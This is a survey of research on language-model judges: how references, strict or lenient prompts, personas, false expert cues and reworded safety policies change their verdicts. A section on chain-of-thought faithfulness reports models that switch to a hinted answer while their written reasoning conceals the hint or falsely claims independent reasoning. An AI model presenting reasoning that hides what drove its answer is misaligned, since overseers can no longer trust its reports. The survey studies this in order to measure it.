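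A reference can also reduce wrongful credit. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares how five models marked answers with and without a worked solution. Without it, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that a human marker gave zero, and gave zero to 9 answers that the human gave full marks. With it, those counts were 2 and 12. Most of the unanimous errors were then wrongful rejections, but mainly because the solution had removed most of the wrongful credit. The increase from 9 to 12 is too small to show that the solution made the models harsher.

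### When faithfulness is the right target

Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators often want faithfulness to the source when a system summarises a document or answers from documents it has retrieved. The 381 rejections by GPT-5.4 count as errors only because the human labels followed the correctness rule. Many of the same verdicts would have been right under the faithfulness rule, but Valjakka and colleagues did not collect labels under it.

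*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) takes the same position for question answering, describing the ideal judge as one that follows its instructions and bases its verdict on the reference provided. An evaluator may have good reason to want this, for example when the reference is newer than the judge's training data. South Korea reorganised its fire-safety codes in 2022, and Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, report that models trained on older text often produce obsolete standards. A judge that relied on its memory could pass an answer based on a repealed rule and reject one based on the current rule.

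This reply justifies rejecting the claim about Oslo, but not the figure of 90, which is faithful to the report. A judge that looked only for explicit statements would wrongly reject the 90 and every other claim the report supports only implicitly, even though faithfulness was the right thing to check. Such a judge suits a narrower purpose, such as checking that a reader can find the exact words in the source.

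Some prompts fall between the faithfulness rule and the correctness rule. The judge prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) allows extra details as long as they "do not change or contradict the answer". A judge that followed this literally would pass "Paris, founded in 1887", because the false date doesn't affect the answer. That is reasonable for counting correct answers, but it would be a bad way to find false statements.

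### A check on answers about fire-safety law

Chae and colleagues built their test from 876 questions that the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, together with the agency's official replies. GPT-4o graded each model's answers, giving a 1 if an answer was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer" (the official reply) and a 0 otherwise. To check the judge, two of the researchers graded answers written by GPT-4o, using the official replies and the relevant laws. They agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.88.

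| | Humans accepted | Humans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejected | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The disagreements were lopsided: the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly credited 0.9%. These percentages are shares of all the answers, so they understate how often an acceptable answer failed. The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and rejected 28.0%, which gives

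$$\frac{10.8}{61.2+10.8}=15.0\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.9}{0.9+27.1}\approx 3.2\%.$$

The judge rejected about 15% of the answers that humans accepted and accepted about 3% of those that humans rejected. These errors lowered its overall acceptance rate to 62.1%, compared with 72.0% for the humans. The judge was grading its own model's answers, so any bias towards its own work should have made it too generous. Chae and colleagues give percentages but not the number of answers checked, which makes the 3% especially uncertain.

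The causes are less clear. Chae and colleagues suggest in one place that the judge rejected correct answers that were not specific enough, and in another that it rejected ones that were more specific than the official reply. The prompt's wording could explain both, because "relative to the gold answer" could lead the judge to treat any difference from the official reply as a fault.

In the paper's worked example, a questioner asks whether open-air vehicle ramps have any places that don't need fire detectors. The agency's official reply says that the ramp may fall under an exemption for places "such as barns" where air flows in from outside, and advises the questioner to consult the local fire station. GPT-4o's answer lists eight exemptions from the technical standard, including the one for barns. The judge rejected this answer, although the humans accepted it.

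Chae and colleagues blame the judge for penalising a useful list. But the list also includes bathrooms and foundries, and the answer doesn't say which exemption applies to a ramp. A strict human examiner might also have rejected the answer, so some of the 10.8% may reflect lenient human grading.

Human examiners can also disagree about how explicit an answer must be. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam essay that reached the right conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decides the case. One examiner wrote that the reasoning "omits" the section. Another called it "implicit but not named" and said that the reasoning supported the conclusion. Two language model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, noted the missing citation and still rated the reasoning "acceptable". Examiners and models agreed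 on what the essay contained, but the examiners disagreed about whether a candidate must name the provision to meet the criterion or only apply it.

### Whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint

The same question arises in research on whether models' written reasoning can be trusted. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. To test this reasoning, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the hint makes the model switch to the suggested answer, they have a judge check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, and call the reasoning "faithful" if it does. Faithfulness here means that the reasoning reflects what produced the answer, and it doesn't involve a source document.

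Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test with a strict criterion. Their judge, gpt-oss-20b, counted reasoning as faithful only if it contained a "clear and explicit" acknowledgement that the hint had influenced the answer. Mentioning the professor but claiming that the answer would have been the same anyway did not count. For three small models, the judge labelled the reasoning unfaithful in about 80% of cases or more, and in nearly all cases when the hint was in the question's metadata or formatting.

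Zaman and Srivastava argue that the criterion confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. They applied two other tests to the cases that had failed. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots, and in the other, they trained the model to unlearn one step of it. Both tests count the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes, because that means the reasoning mattered. The unlearning test did so in more than half of the usable cases for Llama-3.2-3B. Results for other models varied widely, and on one dataset neither test counted any of Gemma-3-4B's reasoning as faithful when the hint came from the professor.

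They also gave models a question without the hint, together with the reasoning the models had written when the hint was present. For the professor hint, adding this reasoning made the suggested answer more likely in all three small models, so the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

One of their own examples shows why this may not reassure someone who relies on the reasoning. A question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model reasons that the path must be complete and correctly answers "closed". With a hint towards "open", it reasons that electricity needs an unobstructed path and concludes that the path must be open. The reasoning may well have helped to produce the answer, but a reader could not tell from it that the hint had played a part. A strict criterion is appropriate for testing whether models disclose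 what influenced them. Zaman and Srivastava accept this use, but deny that a missing acknowledgement proves the reasoning unfaithful in a broader sense.

Their judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also unreliable. It agreed with their hand labels on 80% of 100 cases, but its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%. Together with the error rates they report, these figures imply that the humans found 16 acknowledgements and that the judge found only 5 of them, while crediting 9 cases that had none. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right 84% of the time. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes overall, but it found only 4 of the 16. The total of 14 acknowledgements that gpt-oss-20b reported was close to the true number because its 11 misses and 9 wrongful credits nearly cancelled out, so an overall rate can look right even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

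Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main tests on cases where the reasoning contained no words from the hint, and the results hardly changed. The judge's errors therefore don't undermine their argument, but they show how hard it is for a judge to recognise an acknowledgement that humans can see.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of judging the same reasoning in 10,276 cases, from 12 open models, where a hint had changed the answer. A set of 38 text patterns, which matched phrases such as "the professor suggested", classified 74.4% of the cases as faithful. When a panel of three language models reviewed the cases the patterns had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% as faithful.

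The gap was widest for hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people, such as a professor's opinion. The combination of patterns and panel classified 97.3% of these cases as faithful, while Sonnet classified 53.9% as faithful. In 883 cases only the combination found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. In a typical example from Young, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it "also" arrives at B. The patterns match the mention of the hint, but Sonnet interprets the text as a claim to have reached B independently and classifies the reasoning as not acknowledging the hint as a reason.

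Sonnet required a causal link, which the patterns ignored, but it didn't require particular words. When a model wrote that an answer fitted the "expected format", Sonnet counted this as an implicit reference to a hint in the metadata, while the patterns missed it. Sonnet classified 69.9% of the metadata hint cases as faithful, compared with 60.4% for the combination.

Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to decide between them. One reason to prefer Sonnet's reading of the professor example is that the model gave a different answer without the hint in every case in the data, so a claim to have reached the hinted answer independently is probably false. But mentioning the hint may be enough if the purpose is only to alert a human reviewer to it.

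The choice of judge also changed which models ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the combination of patterns and panel, but seventh under Sonnet. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 94.8% under the combination and 74.8% under Sonnet, a 20-point difference that comes from the judging alone. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39%, but it used a different prompt and a different version of the model, so its figure isn't directly comparable.

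## How strict, lenient and detailed instructions shift verdicts

A judge can apply the right rule too harshly or too generously, which is a different fault from following a wrong rule, such as one that penalises true additions. Evaluators often respond by adding a phrase such as "be strict" or "accept equivalent wording" to the prompt. This can change how many answers pass without making the judge better at telling good answers from bad.

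### Moving the pass mark

Suppose a judge forms an impression, from 1 to 5, of how well an answer meets a criterion, and passes the answer if the impression reaches a certain mark. It grades 100 answers that deserve to pass and 100 that don't. Its impressions are informative but imperfect:

| Impression | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserving answers | 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Undeserving answers | 40 | 30 | 20 | 8 | 2 |

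In the simplest case, "be strict" raises the pass mark and leaves the impressions as they were.

| Pass mark | Deserving answers rejected | Undeserving answers passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 60 | 69% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 80% |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 80% |
| 5 | 60 | 2 | 69% |

Raising the pass mark from 3 to 4 removes 20 cases of wrongful credit but adds 20 wrongful rejections. The judge could reduce both errors at once only if its scores better separated answers that deserve credit from those that don't.

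Balanced accuracy can also change a lot even when the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad stays the same. It rises by 11 points when a lax judge's pass mark goes from 2 to 3, and falls by 11 when an already strict judge's pass mark goes from 4 to 5. An evaluator who sees only balanced accuracy might conclude that strict wording made one judge better and the other worse. Plain accuracy also depends on the share of answers that deserve to pass. If that share is 80%, a pass mark of 3 gives 86% accuracy and a pass mark of 4 gives 74%, but if it is 20%, the two figures swap. The only safe way to interpret a change of prompt is to look separately at how often the judge passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones.

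Real judges are messier than this, since an instruction may also change what they look for.

### Partial satisfaction and requirement expansion

Peng and colleagues' test set, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each pairing one criterion with a research report (1,615 cases) or a coding agent's log (843). Before labelling, the researchers removed about 6% of the criteria they had collected because nobody could label them reproducibly. One required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date. Hired annotators and an internal group then independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

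The annotators' guidelines were meant to prevent both overly strict and overly lenient verdicts. Annotators had to accept clear paraphrases and add no requirements of their own, but they also needed positive evidence that everything in the criterion was met. For example, an agent's announcement that it would run the tests did not count as running them.

When the researchers read the wrong verdicts of frontier models, they found two main patterns. In one, called partial satisfaction, the judge treats partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion. For example, one criterion required all the information in a report to fall between 2019 and 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the report because its stated period was correct, but missed that the report also used older evidence. Another criterion required a coding agent to merge similar tests into parameterised ones. GPT-5.4 identified some merged tests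 but missed the ones the agent had left separate.

Requirement expansion is the opposite mistake. In one case, a report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. The annotators marked the criterion as met, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed the report because, in the researchers' description, it "does not explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure". The judge did not make the small inference from the report's description to the criterion, and required an explicit label.

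Some of the published errors fit neither pattern well. One rule required a coding agent to read a file before editing it. The agent edited a file it had just created, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed this, treating the contents as already known. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but the agent broke the rule as written, and the annotators failed it. Another criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English reply because it matched the language of the user's prompt. Moving the pass mark would not obviously fix that error, since the judge had applied a different criterion.

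A judge's strictness also depends on what it is grading. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini accepted partial reasoning and near matches, while Opus 4.7 was strict, particularly about facts and formatting. The three models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on each model's tendencies than on how hard the criterion is. An evaluator who replaces one judge with another of similar accuracy may therefore get different errors, with the new judge too lenient where the old one was too strict, or the reverse.

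### What strict and flexible wording did

Peng and colleagues then added a short instruction to the end of their default prompts. The Flexible version tells the judge to accept paraphrases and not to require exact keywords. The Strict version allows a pass only when the answer meets the criterion "explicitly and completely". It requires the judge to fail an answer that only implies the point, leaves it unclear, or omits any detail the criterion asks for.

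The Strict version thus requires an answer to be both complete and explicit. The annotators' guidelines also require completeness, since they fail an answer that omits something mandatory, but they don't require explicitness. The Strict instruction would probably reduce partial satisfaction and encourage requirement expansion, and a judge that followed it would give roughly the verdict seen on the GitHub filters. The Flexible version adds less, because the default prompt for research reports already tells the judge to look for the same meaning in different words.

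The researchers tried both versions with six models on a fixed 20% of the cases. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy from the default prompt, in percentage points. It lists the models from best to worst on the full set of coding logs.

| Judge | Reports: Flexible | Reports: Strict | Coding: Flexible | Coding: Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
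| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

On coding logs, the same strict sentence lowered Kimi K2.6's score by more than nine points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by almost twelve. Flexible wording lowered the coding scores of five of the six models. On research reports, the changes were smaller and followed no clear pattern.

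Peng and colleagues read this as evidence that weaker models are more sensitive to prompt wording. Kimi K2.6 doesn't fit that reading well, since it was the strongest of the six on coding logs but had the second-largest reaction to the Strict prompt. The direction of the change follows the ranking better than its size does, because strict wording hurt the three stronger models and helped the three weaker ones. This would happen if the weaker judges had been passing too much and the stronger ones had already been about strict enough. The published comparison gives only balanced accuracy, so it can't confirm this.

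The subset is also small enough for a few verdicts to shift the score. Only 145 of the 843 coding cases have an unmet criterion. If the subset kept that proportion, it contained about 29 such cases, spread over the four categories that Peng and colleagues average. Catching one more would then raise the overall score by about 1.7 points, so a gain of 11.8 points could come from just seven verdicts. A loss of 9.2 points is more robust, because a judge would have to reject about 26 more of the roughly 140 met criteria. Chance variation between runs is a smaller concern, because repeated runs of the same prompt on coding logs varied by about a point or less.

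Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote does not correct a badly placed pass mark. If $p$ is the chance that one call gives the right verdict, a majority of three calls is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

Voting raises the chance of a right verdict to about 0.90 when $p$ is 0.8, but lowers it to about 0.10 when $p$ is 0.2. It therefore reduces random errors but makes habitual ones more likely. On coding logs, voting added one to four points for most of the six models, but GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes and lost 3.6 with nine.

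### Longer and more detailed prompts

Evaluators also add detail to a judge's prompt to try to make its verdicts more exact. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested this with 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. With the verified answers in view, the judges marked 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The base prompt was a minimal instruction. The short prompt added guidance and four examples, and the long one added marking principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples.

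Average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt. What changed was "leniency", which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a judge's errors that are wrongful credit:

$$\text{leniency}=\frac{\text{wrongful credit}}{\text{wrongful credit}+\text{wrongful rejection}}$$

Leniency fell from 81.3% under the base prompt to 52.4% under the long one. The measure doesn't account for the number of errors, so a judge whose only mistake was too generous would have a leniency of 100%. The counts can be recovered from the reported error totals. Each row below covers 12,000 verdicts.

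| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrongful credit | Wrongful rejection | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Compared with the base prompt, the long prompt prevented 81 wrongful credits but added 150 wrongful rejections. Most of the fall in leniency therefore comes from wrongful rejections, which nearly tripled. On these numbers, the long prompt seems to have simply made the judge stricter, and it added more errors than it prevented.

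The labels make that conclusion less secure. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the correct label whenever at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed. This rule labelled 553 of the 600 items, and they resolved the other 47 by hand. All the designs agreed on 429 items, so no judge could be counted as wrong on those, and all the recorded errors come from the remaining 171.

| Prompt | 124 items labelled by majority: wrongful credit | Wrongful rejection | 47 items labelled by hand: wrongful credit | Wrongful rejection |
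|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 14 | 297 | 62 |
| Short | 24 | 33 | 259 | 70 |
| Long | 20 | 139 | 229 | 87 |

Of the 150 extra wrongful rejections, 125 are on items that the judges labelled themselves. On those items, a "wrongful rejection" means only that a judge failed an answer that at least nine tenths of the designs had passed. Two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced 80 of the 139 wrongful rejections on these items under the long prompt. On the hand-labelled items, the long prompt removed 68 cases of wrongful credit and added 25 wrongful rejections. Accuracy on the hand-labelled items rose from 61.8% to 66.3%, but the effect of prompt detail was not statistically significant.

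The wording of the long prompt offers an explanation. Even when the final answer matches the reference, the judge must check that the reasoning behind it is "logically sound and free of critical errors". Any critical error, or any wrong or missing part, fails the whole response. If a response reaches the right number through a faulty argument, a judge with the minimal prompt would probably pass it, but a judge that follows the long prompt should fail it. If most of the designs pass it, the stricter verdict counts as an error against the majority label.

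Vaugrante and Hagendorff's long prompt may have changed the criterion as well as adding detail. Valjakka and colleagues separated the two by writing short and long versions of each rule, and found that the rule mattered far more than the layout. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not make that comparison. They recommend minimal prompts, which is reasonable if only the final answer counts, but a minimal prompt leaves out any requirement for sound reasoning. They acknowledge that using the judges' own consensus weakens their findings about accuracy.

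Leniency varied even more between models than between prompts, ranging from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect some favouritism, because Gemini 3.7 Flash was marking answers by another Google model. Lowering reasoning effort did not significantly change accuracy or leniency.

Detail helped more clearly in another of their tests, which used human ratings as the labels. Judges rated the toxicity of 521 sentences under a base prompt and a long one, which described each point on the scale and gave examples that people had rated. The long prompt raised agreement with people from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect, and cut the average error from 0.68 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. For sentiment, agreement was about 0.96 whatever the prompt. Part of the gain on toxicity came from clarifying a confusing scale that ran from −3 to 3, but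 it makes sense that detail should help most when the standard depends on a loosely defined word like "toxic".

In an earlier paper, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2024), Murugadoss and colleagues gave judges increasing amounts of instruction about the quality being graded and found that highly detailed instructions helped only a little. A measure that used no grading prompt, based on how predictable the text was to a model, sometimes matched human ratings better. The judges tested are now old, and the result is not a reason to leave out requirements that only the prompt can supply.

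### Strict and lenient personas

Another way to change strictness is to give the judge a persona. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave six personas to five small open models. The strict persona is a "highly critical academic reviewer" who penalises vagueness and missing steps and lowers the score when uncertain. The lenient one is a "supportive teacher" who gives partial credit and rewards effort. The judges compared answers in mathematics, science and general reasoning with a reference, and a program decided whether each verdict was right. Each figure below averages 64,824 verdicts. A "quick" judge could write only ten tokens, while a "reasoned" one could reason at length before giving its verdict.

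| Judge | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, quick | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, reasoned | 83.70% | 78.34% | 81.26% |
| Phi-4-mini, quick | 88.22% | 86.86% | 86.93% |
| Phi-4-mini, reasoned | 87.61% | 75.70% | 86.51% |
| Qwen3-4B, quick | 87.56% | 89.02% | 89.71% |
| Qwen3-14B, quick | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% |

The lenient persona lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by ten points when it answered quickly. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model began judging whether the attempt was reasonable, and so accepted wrong answers. The strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by twelve points when it reasoned first, apparently because the reasoning led it to abandon correct verdicts. These explanations are plausible, but the published figures are overall accuracies and do not separate wrong answers accepted from correct answers rejected. Qwen3-4B's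 quick verdicts improved under all six personas, so any extra instruction at the start of the prompt may have helped it, whatever its strictness.

The personas' instructions about partial credit and missing steps also conflict with the main prompt, which instructs the judge to ignore the reasoning and look only at the final answer. Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts barely changed with the persona, which was correct for this task. That stability may not carry over to criteria such as "explains the risks clearly", where being strict or lenient could legitimately change the verdict.

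Longer reasoning made some judges more sensitive to the choice of persona. With reasoning, the gap between the best and worst persona widened from 1.06 to 11.74 points for Phi-4-mini and from 0.55 to 1.36 for the larger Phi-4, but narrowed from 10.49 to 6.15 for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

### Being told that an answer has failed

A judge's verdict can also shift when its prompt reports someone else's opinion of the answer. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check an agent's work. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had found some requirements unmet or, in another version, all of them met. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

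Brown and colleagues call the first version a severity cue and the second a leniency cue. On four of the five datasets, severity cues turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than leniency cues did, so the judges were more easily led to reject good work than to approve bad work. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repairs, where the coding agents' logs often contained passing tests. Those tests may have made good work harder to reject.

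These cues are claims about one particular answer and don't change the standard. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to mark which kinds of error a log contained, telling it in a note that certain errors were present affected its marking far more than asking it to check for them. "Check whether the answer invents a cause" is therefore probably a safer instruction than "this answer has been flagged for inventing a cause".

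A judge given a severity cue sometimes justified a lower mark by adding requirements. One task required three distinct, non-empty macros in the text editor Vim. Without the cue, the judge found every requirement met and gave 100% for completeness. With the cue, it confirmed that the output was correct and that the macros were distinct and non-empty, but gave 88% because it considered two of them not "meaningful", which the task did not require.

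More often, the Claude judges investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert, without inventing anything. This happened in 67% of the harmful reversals by Sonnet 4.6 and about 75% of those by the Opus model. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a database, noted that the expert disagreed, and failed the work.

Brown and colleagues also tried a one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. With Sonnet 4.6, the warning cut the share of correct verdicts that the cue overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the cue corrected from 30% to 12%. Only about a third of such corrections came from better investigation, so many of the corrections the warning prevented were lucky.

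## How rewording without a change of meaning shifts verdicts

Evaluators who add "be strict" to a prompt want some verdicts to change, but they also edit prompts without meaning to change the standard, as when they tidy a sentence, swap in a synonym or move an exception to the top. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) requires a judge to keep its verdict when only the wording of the standard changes, and to shift it in the right direction when the standard becomes stricter or more lenient. The second requirement is needed because a judge that ignored its instructions would meet the first.

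### Rewriting a safety policy

Weng and colleagues studied judges that read a log of an AI agent's actions alongside a written safety policy, then label the behaviour safe or unsafe. The policy lists six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as assisting with fraud or sharing user data without authorization. Another model rewrote the policy in five ways. The table shows how each kind of rewrite changes the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

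| Rewrite | Meant to keep the meaning? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Yes | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." |
| Synonyms | Yes | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." |
| Moved exception | Yes | Sharing is acceptable after verified authorization, and a violation without it. |
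| Weaker obligation | No | "The agent should avoid sharing private information without reasonable indication of authorization." |
| Safe behaviour first | No | Checking authorization before sharing is appropriate, and sharing without a check is unsafe. |

Three annotators compared rewrites with the original on six points: the strength of the obligation, the behaviour it covers, the exceptions, who must justify an action, the default verdict when evidence is unclear, and how serious a risk must be to count. A rewrite passed as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to keep the meaning, 97% passed the first time, and the model rewrote the rest until they passed. The annotators found a change in 70% of the other two kinds of rewrites.

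This check is demanding, but the worked examples may still not preserve the rule's meaning. A company can authorize sharing a customer's data without the customer's consent, so replacing "authorization" with "consent" may change the rule. The version with the moved exception also explicitly permits authorized sharing, while the original just doesn't forbid it.

### Subtracting the judge's own noise

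Judges' verdicts also vary when nothing in the input changes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models choose between the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the question. The variation was concentrated in some questions, and on more than a quarter of the 29, the judge gave the same verdict every time.

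A raw count of changed verdicts would blame the wording for this noise. Weng and colleagues therefore calculate an excess flip rate for each type of rewrite $T$:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T) = P_{\text{flip}}(T) - P_{\text{rerun}}$$

$P_{\text{flip}}(T)$ is the share of cases where the verdict changes after the rewrite, and $P_{\text{rerun}}$ is how often two runs of the same prompt disagree. The estimate of $P_{\text{rerun}}$ comes from three runs per case at temperature zero.

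The table gives the results for four small models and one large one, GPT-5.6-sol. The first four columns of figures are excess flip rates, and the last two are raw rates.

| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Moved exception | All three | Identical reruns | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 6.8% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 32.0% |
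| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 6.3% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues' headline figure is that equivalent rewrites flip up to 9.1% of verdicts, after subtracting the rate at which verdicts flip when the same prompt is rerun. That figure is for DeepSeek when an exception was moved, but Gemini's figure when the sentence structure changed is higher, at 10.4%. Subtracting the rerun rate matters for GPT-5.4-mini, whose verdicts changed after 7 to 9% of the rewrites but almost as often when the prompt stayed the same.

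The last column shows the effect of replacing a strict policy with a lenient one. The strict policy uses "must not" and treats doubtful cases as unsafe, while the lenient one uses "should avoid" and leans towards safe. This switch changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, the expected direction for a more lenient policy.

For every judge Weng and colleagues tested, the change of standard altered at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

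The size of the reaction may be a bigger problem. Each case in ASSEBench, the collection of agent logs used for this test, has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the two labels agree. DeepSeek still changed its verdict on 68% of the clear cases, and even Claude and Gemini changed theirs on about 30%. The human labellers worked from different instructions, so not all of these changes are errors. But they suggest that the judges went too far in the right direction, which a test of direction alone can't detect.

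### Why moving an exception did the most harm

Among the equivalent rewrites, moving the exception had the largest effect on every small judge except Gemini, although the effect on GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance. Weng and colleagues suspect that placing the exception at the top makes it more prominent, so the judge treats it as a test to apply to every case.

In one case, an agent republished copyrighted material from a public health website. Both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek also labelled the behaviour safe in all three runs of the original policy, and when only the sentence structure changed. When the exception was moved to the front, DeepSeek labelled the behaviour unsafe, citing the rule against sharing private or confidential information without verified authorization. The material was public, so that rule did not obviously apply. The synonym rewrite also changed the verdict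 to unsafe. DeepSeek's stated reasons fit the prominence explanation, though they may be rationalisations.

Irrelevant text can also make judges apply a policy more strictly. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of the small judges' verdicts changed, and 35 of the 43 changes went from safe to unsafe. These are raw counts, so some of the changes are noise.

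### What the larger judge changed

GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips and still responded to the change of standard, always in the right direction. This is close to meeting the two-sided requirement. However, it is only one large model, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did almost as well on the same policy.

Subtracting the rerun rate also makes noisy judges look slightly more stable than they are. Weng and colleagues compare the verdict after a rewrite with the majority of three reruns, but they compare the reruns with each other in pairs, and a majority varies less than a single run. If a judge calls a case unsafe on 20% of runs, two runs will disagree 32% of the time, but a new run will disagree with a majority of three only 26% of the time. A rewrite with no effect would then have an excess flip rate of about −6 points. This bias can't exceed half the rerun rate, so for GPT-5.6-sol it could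 hide a real effect of up to about three points.

### The Policy Invariance Score and the Judge Card

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 5\,(0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1-R) + 0.3\,U)\bigr)$$

$\Delta$ is the excess flip rate for all equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that go in the expected direction. $U$ is the share of all flips that occur on clear cases after equivalent rewrites, which Weng and colleagues consider unreasonable. For Claude, $\Delta$ is 0.036, $R$ is 1 and $U$ is 0.31, which gives a score of about 0.46.

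| Judge | Unreasonable share of flips | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 31% | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 0.03 to 0.41 |

Gemini has a range because many of its replies were unreadable, and the lower score counts those as flips.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice. They tried 2,000 random sets of weights on the four small judges, and GPT-5.4-mini came first almost every time. They also chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result would land near zero. Without it, the gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini's worst case would be much smaller, at 0.94 against 0.81 instead of 0.70 against 0.03.

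A bigger weakness is that $U$ dominates the score. It accounts for almost nine tenths of Claude's deduction and all of GPT-5.6-sol's. Unlike $\Delta$, $U$ isn't corrected for rerun noise, so GPT-5.6-sol is labeled "Fragile" even though its verdicts changed no more often after equivalent rewrites than after identical reruns. $U$ also depends on which cases each judge evaluated. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's ASSEBench cases were clear, compared with two thirds of Claude's and DeepSeek's, so GPT-5.4-mini had less opportunity for unreasonable flips.

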